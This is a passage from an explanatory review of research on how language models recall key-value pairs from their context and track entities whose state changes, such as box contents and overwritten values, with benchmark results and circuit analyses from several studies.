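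Models need much more training to learn longer lists. Among the runs that succeeded, the median number of steps for K pairs was roughly 766 · K^2.58 in one implementation and 667 · K^2.12 in another, so doubling the number of pairs took about four to six times as many steps. The true relationship may be steeper or flatter, because these figures exclude the runs that never learned the task.

A different theoretical limit applies to relations stored in a model's weights. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, shows that the total size of a layer's keys has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of these relations divided by the model's width. This doesn't cap the number of new pairs a model can recall from a text, since one learned rule, such as "find the matching label", can work for any names.

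Hard limits on fresh pairs do exist for linear attention, a cheaper design that compresses everything the model has read into a matrix of fixed size. In its simplest form, the matrix is the sum of v_j k_jᵀ over all pairs, where k_j is the key vector of pair j and v_j its value vector. Looking up key i gives

v_i (k_i · k_i) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j (k_j · k_i)

When a model looks up a key, it retrieves the right value plus noise from all the other pairs. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) shows that, for random keys, the noise becomes a serious problem once there are more pairs than the key vectors have dimensions.

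The limit is higher if the model only has to choose from a known set of answers. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) finds that capacity then grows almost as fast as the square of the key dimension. With 128 dimensions, that could mean thousands of pairs rather than about a hundred. This limit doesn't apply to ordinary attention, which keeps separate keys and values for every token.

### Newer and larger models

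Some newer models can reliably recall a value from among eight pairs. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) gave four hybrid models, which combine linear and ordinary attention, a dictionary of eight entries such as "mango=wood" and asked for one value. Each model was right at least 99 per cent of the time. The prompts used a chat format, contained no filler and included the beginning of the answer, so the test may have been easier than Ravulapalli and Chadha's. On the other hand, the right word had to outrank every other word in the vocabulary, not just a small pool of tasks.

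In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) filled the prompt with invented facts about drugs, each giving a numerical value for a combination of compound, target and type of test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact value 99 to 100 per cent of the time at every load from 10 to 7,000 facts. It failed only when the prompt no longer fitted into its context window. It also made no mistakes on a set of 1,000 almost identical facts.

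Each run had only 10 to 30 questions per load, but five runs gave nearly the same results, so a large hidden error rate is unlikely. Zahn and Chana's result is more credible because they had a reason to look for weaknesses in the model's own recall, as they propose storing facts in an external database, and they write that they had expected to find some.

GPT-4o did much worse, but apparently not because it ran out of capacity. With 1,000 facts, it got 93 per cent right in one run and none in the other four. A model running out of capacity would probably get some right in every run. Zahn and Chana suggest that it may have refused to answer or hit a prompt-length limit.

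The result for Claude is a strong reason not to assume that the small numbers for Pythia apply to frontier models. We can't infer from it how capacity depends on size, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's parameter count. It also doesn't show that Claude has thousands of generic labels. Each question names the compound and the target, which come before the value in the text, so the model could use the lexical mechanism without keeping track of the fact's position in the list.

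## Tracking entities whose state changes

The drug facts that Claude recalled so well stayed true to the end of the prompt. In a story, Tim may give his hammer to Sally, and a model that goes back to the sentence about Tim's hammer will then give an outdated answer. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced what has become the standard test for this, the boxes task. A text lists what several boxes contain, describes some additions, removals and moves, and ends with a question about one box. A short version could go like this:

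"Box 0 contains the lamp, Box 1 contains the pear, Box 2 contains the bell, Box 3 contains the coin. Put the book into Box 1. Move the pear from Box 1 to Box 2. Remove the lamp from Box 0. Put the key into Box 3. Remove the key from Box 3."

| Box | Operations affecting it | Right answer | Answer copied from the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | nothing | lamp (wrong) |
| 1 | 2 | book | pear (wrong) |
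| 2 | 1 | bell and pear | bell (wrong) |
| 3 | 2 | coin | coin (right) |

A model that ignored every operation would still be right about Box 3 and about any box that no operation mentions. Such cases can greatly inflate scores. Kim and Schuster re-examined a 2021 experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas, in which a probe identified the contents of beakers about 75 per cent of the time. In nearly 88 per cent of cases, the beaker either had its original contents or ended up empty, so there was an easy shortcut. In the remaining cases, the probe was right 3 per cent of the time.

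Each scenario in the full boxes task has seven boxes, with up to three objects each, and 12 operations. Kim and Schuster generated 2,200 scenarios and asked about every box at the start and after each operation, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario. An answer counted as correct only if it named all the objects in the box and no others. Their baseline picks up to three objects at random from those mentioned in the same clause as the box.

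"Entity Tracking in Language Models" tested whether models could say what each box contained after a series of operations that moved, added or removed objects. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Flan-T5, all from 2022 or earlier. When a box's contents had changed, only the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 consistently beat the random baseline. Its accuracy fell as more operations affected the box, but it was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations. The Flan-T5 models and GPT-3, despite its 175 billion parameters, mostly repeated the first description. The operations also often led GPT-3 to a wrong answer when repeating that description would have been right.

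Text-davinci-003 did worse with instructions such as "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which don't name the objects, and its accuracy quickly approached the baseline as the number of operations grew. In the basic task, a model can find every relevant object by searching for clauses that mention the box, whereas these instructions require it to work out what Box 1 contained at the time of the move.

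Small models can learn the basic task. Kim and Schuster fine-tuned T5-base, which has about 250 million parameters, and it became nearly perfect on texts like those in its training data. After training on sequences of at most two operations, it got more than 45 per cent of longer sequences right. A copy trained from random weights learned to answer almost always that the box was empty, so T5's earlier training on ordinary text must have helped.

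### Training on code

All the GPT-3.5 models that Kim and Schuster tested had trained on large amounts of code, and all outperformed the GPT-3 models. Code might help because programs constantly change the values of variables, and predicting the next line often requires the current value. But OpenAI had disclosed little about how the models differed, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared open models with versions that had received further training on code.

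The code versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B were clearly better than the base models at tracking boxes whose contents had changed. The gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B. DeepSeek's code version had trained on 2 trillion additional tokens, four times as many as Llama 2's, so the amount of code may matter as well as model size. The code versions had also trained for longer than the base models, so comparing them with versions trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text would show how much of the gain comes from code.

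Additional training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit. Alignment tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and hold conversations, helped the models without extra code training, especially the smaller ones, but sometimes made the code models worse. The best model was the instruction-tuned Code Llama 70B, which had both code training and alignment tuning. It was right 64.9 per cent of the time when at least one operation had affected the box.

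### The circuit for finding an object

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how LLaMA-7B answers questions about seven boxes. Their texts contained no operations, so the study explains how the model looks up an object but not how it updates one. They used path patching, which replaces the signal that one part of a model sends to another, and found 72 attention heads that matter for the answer. For a text such as "The lamp is in Box F, the bell is in Box Q. Box Q contains the", these heads work roughly as follows:

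1. Structure readers gather information about the clause "the bell is in Box Q" at its letter Q.
2. Position detectors, at the Q in the unfinished sentence, work out where in the list the right object is.
3. Position transmitters carry this position to the last word.
4. Value fetchers use it to attend to "bell" and copy the object into the answer.

The first group's role is the least certain, because Prakash and colleagues inferred it only from where the heads attend. In the second and third groups, about 70 per cent of the heads carried the object's position, which fits the evidence for an order subspace in the boxes' activations.

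The same 72 heads also accounted for most of the performance of three fine-tuned versions of the model. In the table, "circuit alone" means that the researchers replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | (original) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.73 |
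| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Prakash and colleagues then copied the value fetchers' outputs from the arithmetic models into LLaMA-7B while it read the same text, which raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved an existing mechanism. But when the researchers searched the arithmetic models separately, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones, so fine-tuning also added heads to the circuit.

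Better lookup doesn't necessarily bring better updating. Kim and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B and FLoat-7B the original boxes task, and the advantage from arithmetic training nearly vanished:

| Test | LLaMA-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues, no operations | 66% | 82% |
| Kim and colleagues, box untouched | 97.9% | 89.3% |
| Kim and colleagues, at least one operation on the box | 4.3% | 5.9% |

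LLaMA-7B probably did so well on untouched boxes because the answer repeats the wording of the description, "Box 0 contains the lamp". Prakash and colleagues had named the object before the box to prevent this kind of copying. On boxes whose contents had changed, neither model beat the random baseline.

### Redirecting the lookup after a swap

Suppose Box R contains the lamp, Box S the bell and Box T the coin, and the text then swaps the contents of R and S. A model could rewrite its record of all three boxes as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could keep the original record and apply the swap when it is asked a question. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) found evidence for the second method in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

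On their account, R and the lamp keep label 0, S and the bell keep label 1, and T and the coin keep label 2. The swap adds a rule for the lookup:

ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

To answer a question about R, the model starts with label 0, changes it to 1 and retrieves the object with label 1, which is the bell. The marker for the first box stays the same even though its contents have changed.

The main evidence comes from patching activations in Gemma 2 9B. Information about the answer came directly from where the text first mentioned the object, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. Patching at the end of that sentence affected only the answer about the box named in the original question. If the model had already updated the whole state by then, the patch should have changed the answers about all the boxes that differed. Patching just before the answer had a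 stronger and more consistent effect on all three boxes.

Oh and Demberg also changed the labels directly. In one group of Gemma 2 9B's attention heads, they shifted the query from one label to another. The heads' strongest attention then moved to the other pair in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for a random shift. When they also shifted the matching keys, the figure fell to 12 per cent, as expected if the heads compare labels. The two Llama models didn't show this cancellation, so the evidence for label matching is weaker in those models. Gemma 3 12B showed a similar pattern to Gemma 2 9B, but the effects were small.

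Most of these experiments involved a single swap. Multiple swaps are harder to handle this way because their order matters. Suppose the text swaps the contents of R and S, then those of S and T, so that box T ends up with the lamp. To work out what T contains, a model has to go backwards through the swaps. T's contents were in S before the second swap and in R before the first. A model that applied the swaps in text order would go from T to S and wrongly answer "bell". Oh and Demberg got consistent results when they added a second swap as a distraction, but that doesn't show that models can combine swaps that affect the same box.

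### Additions and removals

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examined the other operations in Code Llama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, and also found no sign of a running inventory. In Code Llama, probes at the last word before the answer predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50. Probes for the location of every object mentioned in the text were less than 30 per cent accurate, where chance is about 12. The model seems to gather the relevant statements in parallel once the question specifies a box, rather than apply the operations one after another in successive layers.

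The model handles added objects much as it handles those in the original description. If Box 1 starts with a pear and the text adds a book, the model has to name both. Patching experiments suggest that it passes along two positions, one for the pear's clause and one for the book's, and uses the same subspace for both. It can therefore assign the book to Box 1 even if the book's clause comes eighth in the text.

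The model handles removals more crudely. It marks the removed object and lowers its score in every box, regardless of which box the instruction names. When researchers erased the mark at the object's word in the instruction, the object returned to the answer, but erasing it at the box number had no effect on the removed object. Probes could also read the correct combination of box and object at the box number, but the model doesn't seem to use it.

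In the original boxes task, this shortcut gives the right answer because each object is in only one box. The researchers predicted that it would fail in three other situations, and tested the model on 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | Code Llama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
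| Two boxes contain the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and later puts it into a box again | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is a little unfair, since a person might assume the writer had confused the boxes. The second is clearer because if Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a spoon, removing the one in Box 0 has no effect on Box 3. Llama 3.1 70B made fewer of these mistakes, but it's a newer model with different training, so the difference may not come from size.

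Erasing the mark at the most effective layer corrected nearly three quarters of the mistakes involving two identical objects. It corrected only 24 per cent of Code Llama's mistakes involving objects that returned, probably because the model also has to determine which instruction came last.

These results show that a model can have a good marker for an entity and still track its state badly. The marker for "Box 3" can stay clear and stable throughout the text, yet the model can wrongly predict that the spoon is gone because it processed the removal without using the marker.

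### Values that are overwritten many times

In the boxes task, several objects can be in a box at once. A patient's blood pressure has only one current value, and each new reading replaces the last. Wang and Sun used updates of this kind for 46 keys, each with between 3 and 400 values, and asked for the latest ones. The accuracy of most models fell roughly as

A(n) = a − b · log n

where n is the number of values per key. On this formula, going from 4 values to 8 costs as many percentage points as going from 200 to 400. At first, most of the wrong answers were values just before the latest one. With more updates, they came from further back, and eventually some had never appeared in the text. Telling the models to forget the earlier values hardly helped.

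The order of the updates also mattered. Wang and Sun normally mixed the updates for different keys. When they instead gave all the updates for one key before moving on to the next, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to some number of updates and then collapsed. Within a model family, larger models handled more updates before their accuracy collapsed.

Across 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better, while context window length made no significant difference. Size and window length together explained 26 per cent of the variation, so models of similar size can still differ a lot, as with the power law for static recall. Wang and Sun left reasoning models out of this analysis because most of them took too long to finish the tests.

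*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) didn't find the same effect of size. The study gave 39 models the same kind of text and asked for either the first or the latest value of each key. Size explained 49 per cent of the variation for first values but only 6 per cent for latest values, and the latter was not statistically significant. The sample included more mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and this may have weakened the relationship. It also included closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so some sizes must be estimates.

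With 300 values per key, the models recalled the first value correctly 25 per cent of the time on average and the latest value 3 per cent of the time. Chattaraj and Raj take this as evidence that models protect early information. But a model that ignored every update would get all the first values right and all the latest ones wrong, just as a model can answer questions about untouched boxes by copying. Good recall of the first value is therefore evidence of good tracking only if the model also recalls the latest one.

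### Current models and written reasoning

Chattaraj and Raj summarise each model's results in a score with a maximum of about 188. Dividing by this maximum gives an average accuracy over the whole range, from 3 values per key to 300:

| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | about 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 91% |

The individual scores may not be exact. GPT-5 reportedly got only 38 per cent of first values right at 300 values per key, so its average can't be above 97 per cent if the test points are joined with straight lines. Still, the gap between o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on latest values is far too large to come from a small calculation error.

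Chattaraj and Raj classed six models, including o1 and o3, as reasoning models, and these did better than the others only at recalling first values. This is weak evidence that written reasoning doesn't help with updating, because the study compared different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning. It also counted GPT-5, which can reason before it answers, as a standard model. Written reasoning ought to help, since a model could write down the new contents of a box after every operation, so that each step involves only one change.

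*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* offers a possible reason why reasoning helps on the boxes task. The information at the box number about what has been removed gets weaker as the list of operations grows, and reasoning breaks the list into shorter pieces. However, the models actually use a mark at the object, and that mark stays fairly stable, so this explanation is doubtful without a direct test. Writing out every intermediate state also has the drawback of filling the text with outdated contents for the same boxes, the kind of interference that Wang and Sun measured.

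Tracking may be easier in more natural texts. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that language models do far better on stories than earlier work suggested, and that people are far from perfect on them. It disputes the idea that tracking requires billions of parameters and extensive training on code. These findings are compatible with the results on the boxes task because the tasks differ. Stories update their characters implicitly, while the boxes task lists operations on arbitrary numbered containers. Kim and Schuster chose such containers because ordinary text contains clues about where things end up, such as eggs often being put in a bowl. A high score on stories is stronger evidence of tracking if the test rules out such clues.

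No single figure describes how well current models track changes. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B answered all of Oh and Demberg's questions correctly, but these involved three boxes, one swap and a choice among the objects in the text. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on overwritten values, but the text always gives the latest value in full. Code Llama 70B scored 64.9 per cent on a harder test that mixed operations, but it is too old to show what the best models can do now.
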